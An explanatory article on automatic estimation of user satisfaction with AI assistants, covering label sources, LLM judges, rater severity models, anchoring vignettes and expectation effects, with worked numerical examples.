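# Automatic estimates of user satisfaction with AI assistants, and how to adjust them for who is rating

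## What a satisfaction estimator predicts

A satisfaction estimator is a model that takes a conversation with an AI assistant and predicts the rating a user would give it. Developers use these models because asking people to rate every reply from every new version of an assistant is slow and expensive. They use the predicted ratings in place of real ones to compare two versions or to search their logs for conversations that went wrong.

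Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, ask for a plan for a weekend in Lisbon and receive the same reply. Ana rates it 5 out of 5 and Ben rates it 3. If a model predicts either score for both users, it will be wrong about one of them. The average, 4, matches neither rating and hides Ben's dissatisfaction, since a rating of 3 or lower usually counts as dissatisfied. The score the model should predict depends on why the ratings differ and what the prediction is for.

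### Input and output

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as predicting a user's satisfaction with one assistant reply in a conversation. The model receives the conversation so far, the user's latest request, the assistant's reply and a description of the task. It may also receive a profile of the user and that person's ratings of earlier conversations, though most estimators work without them. The output is a whole number from 1 to 5. On the participants' scale, 1 means very dissatisfied, 3 means neutral, with some inspiration but too little detail, and 5 means that no better response comes to mind. The paper counts scores of 3 or below as dissatisfied, including neutral ones. Other estimators predict a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or one of three classes (satisfied, neutral, dissatisfied), as in *LLM-guided Plan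 and Retrieval* (2025).

A conversation-level rating is a single score for the whole exchange. It captures the overall impression but does not show which replies caused it, even though one or two can determine the whole experience. Turn-level ratings show where the failure occurred but require many more labels.

Estimators also differ in whether they use the user's next message. A model that scores old logs can use a following "thanks" or "no, that's wrong", but no such reaction exists when a model scores a reply that no user has read yet. In *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore had people rate each turn before reading the user's reaction, while most of the earlier datasets they list used ratings made after it. High accuracy on logs is weak evidence that the same model can judge replies no user has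 read.

### Where the labels come from

The most direct label is the user's own rating. Wang and colleagues recruited 115 native Chinese speakers, gave them planning tasks (recipes, gifts, trips, learning a skill) and asked them after each conversation to rate every reply. The 8,060 ratings average 4.23, and about 16% of them are 3 or lower. Deployed products usually collect only optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) compared a week of thumbs in Microsoft's Bing Copilot with the gratitude and complaints in what users typed. The thumbs were more positive than the typed feedback, so an estimator trained on thumbs alone learns from a sample that is too positive.

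Outside annotators, people who rate a conversation they did not take part in, can label any log. Sun and colleagues hired 40 of them to rate 6,800 dialogues, with at least three annotators on each. After the researchers removed annotators who were out of line with the rest, agreement by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.574. This figure measures how well the annotators agree with each other, not how closely they match the user. The instructions tied each score to whether the system understood and fulfilled the request, with 3 as "normal", and 83% of the ratings in the Chinese online-shopping part of the data are 3. A 3 there marks an ordinary turn, but a 3 from one of Wang and colleagues' participants marks a failure, so a model fitted to one dataset will misread the other even if both groups felt the same.

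Behaviour is the easiest label to collect, since users produce it anyway. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort negative feedback into four types: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something the reply left out. In the long conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. These labels are noisy. Some of the praise came from users encouraging a model to carry on with harmful requests, and dissatisfaction often looks like ordinary conversation. In the customer-service records that Sun and colleagues examined, after the system misunderstood a request, 64.3% of users simply added information, 17.1% switched to a human agent and 9.7% quit.

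*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a user's next message reveals dissatisfaction with the previous reply. The researchers took 107 English ChatGPT dialogues in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them, and asked models to pick out the messages that followed such replies, 17.8% of the total. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing would also score 17.8%. Given only the user's next message, GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% without examples, and BERT, a small language model they fitted to the task, scored 33.1%. With only 824 messages, the gap between the two models means little, but both scored far below 100%. The errors are easy to understand. One dissatisfied user, who had asked for an Instagram bio, wrote only "SHORTER". Another user pasted a line of code mostly unrelated to the previous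 reply, and GPT-5.1, when also shown that reply, mistook the harmless change of topic for a complaint.

Some systems mix the sources. *Large scale hybrid approach for predicting user satisfaction with conversational agents* describes how Amazon's Alexa combined explicit user feedback with two models, one fitted to users' feedback and one to annotators' labels. This raises coverage but combines different quantities. Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, distinguish a construct, the abstract thing one wants to know, from the measure that stands in for it. Satisfaction is a construct, and a thumbs rating, an annotator's score and a rephrased question are all measures of it. An estimator learns to predict whichever measure its developers collected.

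### From regression to LLM judges

The first widely used estimator was PARADISE, which Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed in 1997 for spoken systems such as telephone timetables. It is a linear regression:

performance = α · N(task success) − Σ wᵢ · N(costᵢ)

The costs are measures such as the number of utterances or of repairs after a misunderstanding. N converts each measure to standard deviations from its mean so that the weights are comparable. The regression then picks the α and wᵢ that best predict users' survey ratings. Once the weights are known, no further surveys are needed. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* reports that, in data from the train-timetable system TOOT, speech-recognition quality predicted satisfaction best, followed by task success and elapsed time.

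Engelbrecht, Gödde and colleagues (2009) report in *Modeling User Satisfaction with Hidden Markov Models* that PARADISE models typically explain about half of the variance in ratings, and they attribute part of the rest to differences between raters. They had 25 people go through the same five scripted dialogues and rate every turn, then built a model that predicts the distribution of ratings at each turn instead of a single number. For the Lisbon plan, such a model would ideally predict that half the ratings are 5 and half are 3. This is more accurate than predicting 4, but it still doesn't identify which user is Ben.

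Neural networks then replaced hand-picked measures. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, a recurrent network did best on the kinds of dialogue it was trained on, while BERT generalized better to new kinds. SPUR, a method from Lin and colleagues, uses a large language model in three steps. GPT-4 first lists up to three reasons for the thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each conversation in a small labelled set. It then condenses those reasons into a rubric of ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. Finally, it scores a new conversation from 0 to 10 on each item and subtracts the dissatisfaction total from the satisfaction total. On Bing Copilot conversations, SPUR reached a weighted F1 (an accuracy score, explained below) of 75.4, compared with 68.3 for GPT-4 without the rubric.

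All of these methods have been superseded, and newer work uses SPUR as a baseline. The usual tool now is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to give a score. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) used a DeepSeek model to score logged coding chats, and manual reviews agreed with it in over 87% of cases. Teams that test customer-service agents often have a second language model play the customer and the judge score the transcript. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) checked such judges against three people who independently rated 150 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.8 correlated at 0.85 with the panel's satisfaction ratings and GPT-5.5 at 0.83, while the comparable ceiling between humans was 0.85. The best judges therefore predict the ratings of a panel of outside readers about as well as another reader does, but this doesn't show how well they predict the ratings of Ana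 and Ben, who are not outside readers.

### What goes into one rating

It helps to write a rating as a sum:

rating = quality of the response + the rater's scale use + the match between the response and this person's preferences + the effect of prior expectations + noise

Quality is what makes a response better or worse for nearly everyone, such as correct opening hours or a route that works. Scale use is how a rater turns an opinion into a number. It includes severity (a stable tendency to score lower than others do for the same conversation), the range of scores a person uses and how good a conversation must be for that person to give it a 4. The match with preferences is how well a response suits a particular person. For example, one person may want a timetable while another wants three ideas. Expectations are what a person thought the assistant could do before it answered. Noise is everything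 else that affects the rating, such as mood, haste or a slip of the finger.

The sum is a simplification, because a rater who uses only 4 and 5 compresses the scale as well as shifting it, and low expectations may matter more for a poor reply than for a good one. Still, it shows that a single pair of ratings can't identify which of the last four terms produced Ben's 3. If he gives 3 to most responses, the likely cause is severity, but if he gives 5 to detailed plans and 3 to short ones, it is probably preference. Separating the terms takes several ratings from the same person, ideally on responses that other people have also rated.

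An estimator with one score for everyone can represent the quality term and the average of the other terms: how severe raters are overall, how many of them like timetables, and what the typical user expected. It cannot represent differences between two people who send the same messages and get the same reply. The conversation reveals a little about such differences, because a user who writes "keep it short" has stated a preference that a model can use. Where the text doesn't reveal them, the estimator that minimises squared error predicts the average rating of everyone who might have been in that conversation, which is 4 for the Lisbon plan. A better language model does not remove the remaining error, because the missing information is not in the text. Scale calibration, which adjusts predictions to how an individual rater uses the numbers, can supply the scale-use term. The preference term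 needs a personalised estimator, which takes information about the rater as input.

### How to measure accuracy, and how it misleads

Four measures recur in this literature.

- Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. It is in points on the scale, and large misses weigh most.
- Correlation shows whether predictions rise and fall with the ratings, from −1 to 1. It ignores a constant shift, so a model that is always exactly one point too high still scores 1.
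- Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises each miss by its square. Predicting 5 for a 3 costs four times as much as predicting 4.
- F1 for dissatisfied turns is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged turns that really were dissatisfied) and recall (the share of dissatisfied turns that the model flagged).

Studies use F1 because the data are imbalanced. *CAUSE* notes that benchmarks for task-oriented systems contain far more satisfied dialogues than dissatisfied ones. In Wang and colleagues' ratings, a model that always answers "satisfied" would be right 84% of the time but would find no dissatisfied turns, so its F1 for detecting dissatisfaction would be zero.

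None of the four shows whether a model can distinguish the turns that satisfied a person from those that didn't. Suppose Ana and Ben rate the same three replies, the third of which is the Lisbon plan, and Ben rates each one two points lower than Ana does. The response model below predicts the average rating of each reply, which makes it the best possible estimator that gives a reply the same score for everyone. The user-average model always predicts the person's own mean rating, whatever the reply.

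| Reply | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | Response model, both users | User-average model, Ana | User-average model, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

| Measure | Response model | User-average model |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE (lower is better) | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Pooled correlation | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.57 | 0.75 |
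| F1 for dissatisfied turns | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Within-user correlation | 1.00 | none |

The user-average model scores best on all four standard measures, but it is useless for improving an assistant because it gives the worst reply and the best reply the same score. Placing Ana above Ben raises its pooled correlation, which is computed over all six ratings together. The within-user correlation removes this advantage by subtracting each user's mean from the ratings, and likewise for the predictions, before correlating them. For both users, the centred ratings are −1, 0 and 1. The response model's centred predictions match these exactly, while the user-average model's are all zero, so its within-user correlation is undefined.

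A similar pattern appears in real data. One of the methods Wang and colleagues compared copies the user's rating of their most similar earlier turn, without using a model to judge the new reply. Its pooled correlation with users' ratings was 0.33, compared with 0.21 for the best LLM judge that had no information about the user. But it scored lower on F1 for dissatisfied turns, at 0.24 compared with 0.30 for a SPUR-style judge. The judges ran on a small model, Qwen3-8B, so a stronger one might narrow the gap in correlation. Still, the reversal is what one would expect if a good part of the copied score's advantage came from knowing how a person rates in general. When adding a user's history raises the pooled correlation, the gain is hard to interpret without the within-user correlation.

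## Strict and lenient raters

A person's past ratings help predict their next one, partly because people use the same five-point scale differently. They differ in how severely they rate, how much of the scale they use, and their cut-offs, which are the levels of quality at which they move from one score to the next. The cut-off between 3 and 4 matters most because it usually determines whether a turn counts as dissatisfied.

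*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) explains cut-offs with an imaginary survey that asks people whether they are elderly, middle-aged, young adults or children. A 45-year-old might answer "elderly" in a country with a low life expectancy and "middle-aged" in the United States. Anyone who used these answers to compare ages in the two countries could be wrong, even though every respondent answered honestly.

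### The crossed model

The simplest model of severity gives each dialogue and each rater a number of its own:

y_ij = μ + dialogue_i + rater_j + error_ij

Here y_ij is the score that rater j gives dialogue i, and μ is the overall mean. The dialogue term is how far dialogue i lies above or below that mean. The rater term is how far rater j's scores tend to lie above or below other people's, so it is negative for a strict rater. The error term includes everything specific to one pairing of rater and dialogue, including preference. If Ben likes timetables more than most people do, the extra point he gives a reply with a timetable is part of the error term. Statisticians call the model crossed because each rater scores several dialogues and each dialogue has several raters. They usually treat the three terms as independent random draws and estimate the variance of each.

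The effect of a strict rater depends on how dialogues are assigned to raters. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on generalizability theory, which splits rating error by source, distinguishes errors that change the order of the rated items from errors that shift all the scores together. If the same five people rate every dialogue, a strict person among them lowers all the averages equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. But a strict person lowers only some of the averages when different people rate different dialogues, which distorts the ranking as well. Both arrangements distort the share of dissatisfied turns, because it depends on a fixed cut-off.

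### Severity on the same scale as quality

The crossed model treats a rating like a length or a weight, so it can predict a 5.6 for a lenient user and an excellent reply. The many-facet Rasch model avoids this by predicting the probability of each score. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it as

log [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

For a conversation with an assistant, θ_n is the quality of conversation n, α_j is the severity of rater j, and δ_i is the difficulty of question i. For example, high marks are harder to earn on "Did the assistant delight you?" than on "Was it polite?" The threshold τ_k is the difficulty of moving from score k − 1 to score k. Sachdeva and Boudol apply the formula to hate speech, where θ is how hateful a comment is, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to the quality of summaries. All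 four quantities are measured in logits (logarithms of the odds), so one unit of severity cancels one unit of quality.

Suppose the Lisbon plan has a quality of 2, Ana's severity is −2 and Ben's is 2, the only question has a difficulty of 0, and the four thresholds are −3, −1, 1 and 3. For Ben, quality minus severity is 0, so he has a 56% chance of giving a 3 and a 21% chance each of giving a 2 or a 4. For Ana, it is 4, so she has a 72% chance of giving a 5 and a 27% chance of giving a 4. If the developers improve the plan by two logits, Ben's expected rating rises from 3.0 to 4.0, but Ana's rises only from 4.7 to 5.0 because she was already near the top of the scale. The crossed model would predict the same rise for both. It is therefore hard to detect improvements to an already good assistant from lenient users' ratings.

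This version of the model still allows raters to differ only in severity. The spacing between thresholds is the same for everyone, so the model misdescribes a person who avoids 1 and 5. Analysts can give each rater separate thresholds, but they then need many more ratings per person. Analysts in the Rasch tradition prefer to keep the model fixed and treat a poor fit as information about the raters or the questions. One check is whether the thresholds rise in order. When nine language models rated comments for violence, Sachdeva and Boudol found thresholds out of order, a sign that the steps of the scale were not working as intended, even though the models' ratings agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.758).

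### A strict user or a badly served one

Both models need raters who score some of the same conversations. Deployed assistants rarely have them, because users rate only their own conversations. Suppose Ana rates three of her conversations 5, 4 and 3, and Ben rates three of his 3, 2 and 1. With μ = 3, the crossed model can explain these ratings in at least two ways.

| Explanation | Ana's three dialogue terms | Ana's rater term | Ben's three dialogue terms | Ben's rater term |
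|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben is strict | +1, 0, −1 | +1 | +1, 0, −1 | −1 |
| Ben is badly served | +2, +1, 0 | 0 | 0, −1, −2 | 0 |

Each row adds up to the same six ratings, but the assistant served both users equally well in the top row and served Ben two points worse in the bottom row. Mixtures of the two also fit, because adding any number c to all of Ben's dialogue terms and subtracting c from his rater term leaves every predicted rating unchanged. In the Rasch model, adding c to both the quality of his conversations and his severity also leaves the predictions unchanged. A thousand more ratings from each user would make their averages more precise but would not help determine c. We can still tell from the ratings that Ben's first conversation went better than his third, because his severity is the same in both and cancels out.

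Software will still estimate a severity for Ben. A random-effects model assumes that conversations have the same expected quality for everyone, so it attributes most of any lasting gap between Ana's and Ben's ratings to the raters themselves. That is reasonable if the assistant works equally well for both. But if Ben writes in a language that the assistant handles badly, subtracting his estimated severity removes the evidence of that problem.

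If Ben's transcripts contain wrong opening hours and Ana's do not, that is evidence that the assistant's errors lowered Ben's ratings. But an estimator that uses the transcripts can account only for the part of quality that shows in the text, and it must have learned from other people's ratings how much such errors matter.

In surveys, differences in how strictly people rate can badly distort comparisons between groups. King and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen on the Indian state of Kerala, which had the country's highest literacy and longevity but also its highest rate of self-reported illness. Bihar, which had poor medical facilities, had one of the lowest rates. Someone who had only the self-reports would conclude that people in Bihar were healthier. Sen could check the self-reports against longevity figures, but most developers have no such outside measure of how well an assistant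 served each user.

### Designs that break the tie

The direct remedy is to have Ana and Ben rate the same conversations. If Ben gives Ana's three conversations 3, 2 and 1, he is two points stricter than she is. If he gives them 5, 4 and 3, he is as strict as she is, and his low scores for his own conversations reflect worse service. Not every pair of raters has to overlap. If Ana and Clara rate some of the same conversations, and Clara and Ben rate some others, the model can compare Ana with Ben through Clara. This design assumes that people judge a stranger's conversation as strictly as their own. It also needs several shared conversations of different kinds, or a difference in taste will look like a difference in severity. Hiring a panel to rate users' logs doesn't help, because it measures the panel's severity rather than Ben's.

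Random assignment works when different people cannot rate the same conversation. Kulikov and Miller (2018), in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, had annotators chat with a randomly chosen version of a chatbot for at least five turns and then rate the conversation from 1 to 4. They modelled each score as the version's quality plus the annotator's bias plus noise. Because assignment is random, a version gets stricter annotators only by chance, so with enough annotators the average scores are comparable even if no one knows how strict each annotator is. Estimating one annotator's bias requires several conversations with that annotator. *Multi-Turn Beam Search for Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2019) took the same approach with 332 annotators, 1,516 dialogues and 29 versions, an average of between four and five dialogues per annotator.

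However, randomising the versions isn't enough to tell whether Ben is strict. If he writes muddled requests, every version will give him poor replies, and the model will count his low ratings as bias. The design supports a fair ranking of the versions, which was the aim of both papers, but the "bias" it estimates combines how strictly a person rates with how hard that person is to help.

Anchoring vignettes, which King and colleagues introduced, address differences between individual raters. To measure how much say people have in their government, the researchers asked respondents to rate their own say from "no say at all" to "unlimited say", and then to rate five invented people on the same scale. Alison, who has the most say, supports a candidate who will probably win and has promised her clean water. Moses, who has the least, cannot vote and "suffers in silence". Moses has the same amount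 of say no matter who rates him, so differences in his ratings reflect differences in how respondents use the scale.

In a survey of 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexicans, who had recently voted out their ruling party. The researchers then replaced each person's answer with its position among that person's own ratings of the vignette characters (below Moses, equal to Moses, between Moses and the next character, and so on). This reversed the order of the two countries, and 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of Moses.

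For assistants, the vignettes could be two fixed transcripts, one poor and one good, that every user rates. A simplified formula from the same paper, which ignores random error, then locates a user's own conversations between them:

position = (own rating − rating of the poor transcript) / (rating of the good transcript − rating of the poor transcript)

Ana's own ratings average 4. If she rates the poor transcript 3 and the better one 5, her position is 0.5, halfway between them. Ben's own ratings average 2. If he rates the transcripts 1 and 3, his position is also 0.5, so he is a stricter rater than Ana but was served equally well. If he rates them 3 and 5, his position is −0.5, so the assistant served him worse than it served the user in the poor transcript. Dividing by the gap between the two ratings also corrects for how much of the scale each person uses.

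King and colleagues state two assumptions. Response consistency means that a person uses the numbers in the same way for the vignettes as for their own case. With assistants this could fail because a wrong answer feels worse when it affects oneself than when it affects a stranger. Vignette equivalence means that everyone perceives a vignette as being at the same level, apart from random error. It fails if the "good" transcript contains a detailed timetable and some users dislike timetables. The safest transcripts would differ in ways that nearly everyone judges alike, such as whether the opening hours are correct. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* later added methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes.

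### What shared conversations reveal

Engelbrecht's experiment with 25 people and five scripted telephone dialogues comes close to the ideal design. Everyone met the same system errors at the same points, so differences in service can explain very little of the disagreement. Engelbrecht, Hartard and colleagues (2009), in *A Closer Look at Quality Judgments of Spoken Dialog Systems*, found that users' ratings already ranged from 3 to 5 on the first turn and that some users later used more of the scale than others. When the researchers rescaled each user's ratings to the same mean and spread, task success explained 24.1% of the variance, up from 14.8%, so differences in scale use had hidden part of its effect. The gain was under 2.5 percentage points for every other feature of the dialogue, so most of the unexplained variance had some other source.

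One such source is a difference in what users value. When the system misunderstood someone, most users lowered their rating, but some raised it. In interviews, those who raised it said they liked the way the system offered help and rephrased its question. Severity cannot explain this, because it changes how high a person's ratings are but never turns a fall into a rise.

*Finding Patterns in User Quality Judgements* (Wolters, Gödde and colleagues) reanalysed the same data and sorted the 25 people into 13 critical and 12 positive raters. After the system had misheard a detail, the critical raters gave 1.8 on average and the positive raters 3.5. The critical raters' scores also fell further from the previous one, by 1.9 points compared with 1.0. A difference in severity could explain the larger drop, as in the Rasch example, where Ben's ratings move more than Ana's because hers sit near the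 top of the scale. The two "types" may also be halves of a continuum, since there were only 25 people and the groups' stability across resampled data only just passed the usual threshold.

Gender, memory span, experience with spoken systems, attitude to them and liking for technology did not predict who was critical. A developer therefore can't infer severity from a short questionnaire of this kind. The result also counts against a version of the vignette method in which only a sample of people rate the vignettes and a model predicts everyone else's cut-offs from their measured traits.

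Engelbrecht and colleagues note in their paper on hidden Markov models that early PARADISE-style regressions predict the mean rating of a group of dialogues, such as all those with one version of a system, more accurately than the rating of a single dialogue. Differences in severity could explain this, because averaging over many people cancels most of them. But averaging cancels random noise just as well, so the result doesn't show how much of the error on single dialogues comes from severity.

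Higashinaka, Minami and colleagues (2010), in *Issues in Predicting User Satisfaction Transitions in Dialogues*, asked whether one model could work for all users despite their individual differences. In a companion paper, *Modeling User Satisfaction Transitions in Dialogues from Overall Ratings* (2010), the same researchers avoided the problem by having one annotator rate the dialogues, "for the sake of consistency", according to how she would have felt as the user. With a single rater, the rater term is the same for every dialogue and becomes part of μ. The labels are consistent, but the estimator learns that annotator's severity, range and cut-offs as if they were everyone's.

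### Who leaves a rating

Severity can also affect who leaves a rating. *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues, 2022) covers 760 users of an experimental conversational agent at Amazon Alexa, of whom 307 left a rating. The agent offered to tell each user a story about a party that included personality questions, such as "are you good at sympathizing with other people's feelings?" The 532 users who accepted were more likely to leave a rating than the 228 who declined (44% versus 32%), and their average rating was higher (3.63 versus 3.00).

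People who were willing to hear a story were more likely to rate and gave higher ratings. This had little effect on the overall average, which was 3.48 across the 307 ratings and would have been 3.44 if both groups had rated equally often and their own averages had stayed the same. This adjustment corrects only for the one difference that the researchers could see. It doesn't account for what the 453 users who didn't rate thought, or for whether, among people who declined the story, those who didn't rate were less happy than those who did.

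Among the 195 people whose answers the researchers could interpret, more agreeable users gave higher ratings (p = 0.02). More extraverted users seemed to as well, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). Together the two traits explained 4.5% of the variance in ratings. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the agent measured agreeableness with only two questions, and people's answers to them were not very consistent in a pilot study (Cronbach's alpha of 0.42, where 1 is perfect consistency). It is unclear whether agreeable users rate the same conversation more leniently or have better conversations, because each user rated only their own, and the researchers point out that a sympathetic, cooperative user can help an agent past its limitations.

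The rating form can also change how severely people rate. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, asked 77 crowd workers to score chatbot replies for readability and coherence on an open-ended scale. Some of them also saw an example reply with a score of 100. When both questions shared a screen, the example raised the average score from 58.92 to 72.94. It also raised agreement between workers in three of four comparisons and slightly lowered it in the fourth. The higher agreement doesn't show that the workers judged the replies better, since they may all have been adjusting from the same number. Developers who change the example between two tests cannot compare the scores. Anchoring vignettes don't supply a number, because the respondent scores the vignette.

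### A reliability of zero

Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, present what looks like strong evidence of severity. They recruited 124 crowd workers to read dialogues in which one person recommends films to another, and to rate each dialogue from the point of view of the person seeking advice. After quality checks, 117 workers remained. Each had rated nine randomly chosen dialogues, for a total of 1,053 evaluations of 200 dialogues, or about five per dialogue. Each evaluation covered 18 dimensions, including satisfaction, trust and rapport, on a five-point scale.

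The researchers measured reliability, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between dialogues, with two models. The one-way model has a term for the dialogue and puts everything else into the error:

ICC(1) = σ²_dialogue / (σ²_dialogue + σ²_residual)

ICC stands for intraclass correlation. The crossed model adds a term for the rater:

single-rater reliability = σ²_dialogue / (σ²_dialogue + σ²_rater + σ²_residual)

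For satisfaction, the one-way model gave 0.00 and the crossed model gave 0.30, which rose to 0.69 for the average of about five raters. Müller and colleagues attribute the gap between the models to differences in how strictly workers rated. They say workers agreed on which dialogues were better, but their baselines differed so much that the agreement showed up only in the crossed model, which filters out personal bias.

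Their own formulas contradict this. The crossed model estimates the rater variance separately, but its formula adds that variance back into the denominator. In the one-way model, the same variance is part of the residual. When raters are assigned to dialogues at random, the one-way residual is therefore roughly the sum of the crossed model's rater and residual variances, and the two formulas give nearly the same answer. Suppose dialogues account for 30% of the variance. Both formulas then give 0.30, whether rater severity accounts for 60% and noise for 10%, or severity for none and noise for 70%. Severity alone therefore cannot reduce one figure to zero while leaving the other at 0.30.

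Chance is not a plausible explanation either. By the researchers' own calculation, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an ICC as low as 0.06, so a true value of 0.30 should have been easy to detect. Random assignment also makes it very unlikely that strict workers happened to receive the best dialogues, which could have hidden the differences between dialogues. Krippendorff's alpha for satisfaction was 0.28, which also suggests an ICC near 0.30. Müller and colleagues treat alpha as discounting severity, but it compares different people's scores for the same dialogue without first removing each person's baseline, so differences in severity lower it too.

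The most likely explanation is a problem in fitting the one-way model. The formulas predict that it will match the crossed model on all 18 dimensions. It did for transparency, where both returned 0.22, but it returned exactly 0.00 for the other 17. *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* warns that the usual calculation is not straightforward when raters vary across items, as they did here. Müller and colleagues published their data and code, so refitting the model could settle the question.

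The crossed figures remain useful without the zero. A reliability of 0.30 means that 70% of the variance in single satisfaction ratings by strangers comes from something other than the dialogue. By the same formula, averaging seven raters gives a reliability of 0.75, the threshold for good reliability in the guideline the researchers follow, and averaging 21 gives 0.90. The figures don't show how much of the 70% is severity, because the formula uses only the sum of the rater and residual variances. Correcting each rater's baseline would make a single rating considerably more reliable if severity makes up most of that 70%, but would help little if most of it is noise and preference. The estimated rater variance would show which is the case, but the paper does not report it.

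Asking each worker more questions is a poor substitute for asking more workers. Müller and colleagues found that ratings of satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to buy were so closely correlated that they amounted to one judgement. Accuracy, usefulness and ease of use formed another cluster, and most of the 18 dimensions followed a single overall impression. Humanness, rapport, novelty, explainability and the adequacy of the interaction were more distinct, but workers agreed less about most of these. The researchers call the pattern a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every specific answer. Some of the overlap may be real, since a recommender that understands the request is also likely to be accurate and useful. Some may also come from differences in how strict the workers were. The researchers correlated scores aggregated by dialogue, and if these are plain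 averages, a dialogue that happened to draw strict workers would score low on all 18 dimensions.

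## What users expect before they start

Ben may have given the Lisbon plan a 3 because he expected a better plan, not necessarily because of strictness or taste. Expectations are predictions, so they can differ from preferences, which are about what a person wants. Ben may want a timetable, for example, without expecting to get one. Expectations can also change much faster than strictness, for instance on the day a company announces a new version.

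### Contrast and assimilation

Marketing researchers developed expectation-confirmation theory to explain customer satisfaction. It holds that people judge a product against what they expected of it. In Oliver's (1980) *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, satisfaction depends on the expectation itself and on disconfirmation, the gap between expectation and experience. A field study of people who did and did not get a flu inoculation supported the model. Bhattacherjee's (2001) *Understanding Information Systems Continuance* applied the theory to software with a survey of online-banking users. Users who said the service had confirmed their expectations were more satisfied, as were those who found it useful, and satisfied users were more inclined to keep using it. A relatively inferior product can therefore satisfy people who expect little of it,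 according to Newcastle University's overview of this research, *Expectation Confirmation Theory*.

A simple linear version of Oliver's model is

satisfaction = a · E + b · (P − E) = b · P + (a − b) · E

where E is the performance a person expected and P is the performance they perceived. If b is larger than a, a higher expectation lowers satisfaction with the same performance. Researchers call this contrast. If a is larger than b, a higher expectation raises satisfaction, which they call assimilation because the rating moves towards the expectation. Suppose Ana expected a plan worth 2 and Ben expected one worth 4. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, Ana ends up one point more satisfied than Ben with the same plan. With the two values swapped, she ends up one point less satisfied.

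Evidence from consumer research is mixed. *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth* (Schiebler, 2019) cites an earlier review that found assimilation more common, but also reports an experiment with 269 people in which neither effect appeared. Messages from other consumers changed what participants expected of a product, but only the product's performance seemed to affect their satisfaction. In that case, a and b in the formula would be equal and E would drop out.

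Assimilation is more plausible when people find performance hard to judge and fall back on what they were told. Lankton and McKnight (2012), in *Examining two Expectation Disconfirmation Theory Models*, found assimilation among less experienced software users. The size of the gap between expectations and performance may matter too. *Expectation Confirmation in Technology Use* combines the older ideas that people overlook small gaps but exaggerate large ones, and that a loss weighs more than an equal gain. The combined model fit well with data from 1,113 people at two points in time. If the model is right, a and b are not constants, and the same advert could raise the ratings of an assistant that falls slightly short of it and lower the ratings of one that falls far short.

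### A travel agent described as a toddler

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond to the same agent when it is described differently. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk thought they were chatting with an AI system, but five customer-support professionals typed the replies. The professionals used a fixed database of flights and hotels and did not know which description each participant had read. Each participant planned a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris and had to choose a hotel package and two flights.

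The first experiment had 140 participants. Four groups read that the bot was modelled after a "trained professional travel assistant", a "shrewd travel executive", a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", and a fifth group read no metaphor. Other people had already rated the professional and the executive as competent, and the professional and the toddler as warm. Before using the bot, participants answered four questions about usability, such as whether it would be frustrating and whether it would meet their requirements. After using it, they answered the same questions in the past tense.

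| Average on a scale from 1 to 5 | Low-competence metaphors | High-competence metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Usability, before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to adopt, after use | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Desire to cooperate, after use | 4.39 | 3.69 |

People who expected a toddler or a teenager started with lower ratings than the others and finished with higher ones, and all four differences are statistically significant. Khadpe and colleagues see this as a contrast effect, and suggest that people forgive fewer mistakes in an agent they believe to be competent. But usability ratings rose in both groups, by 1.61 points with the low-competence metaphors and by 0.48 with the others. Even the "professional" did better on average than people had expected, so a smaller pleasant surprise explains its lower rating better than disappointment does.

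The metaphor might also have changed only the standard people used, if they meant that the bot was very usable compared with what they would expect from a toddler. That cannot easily explain why they were also more willing to keep using it.

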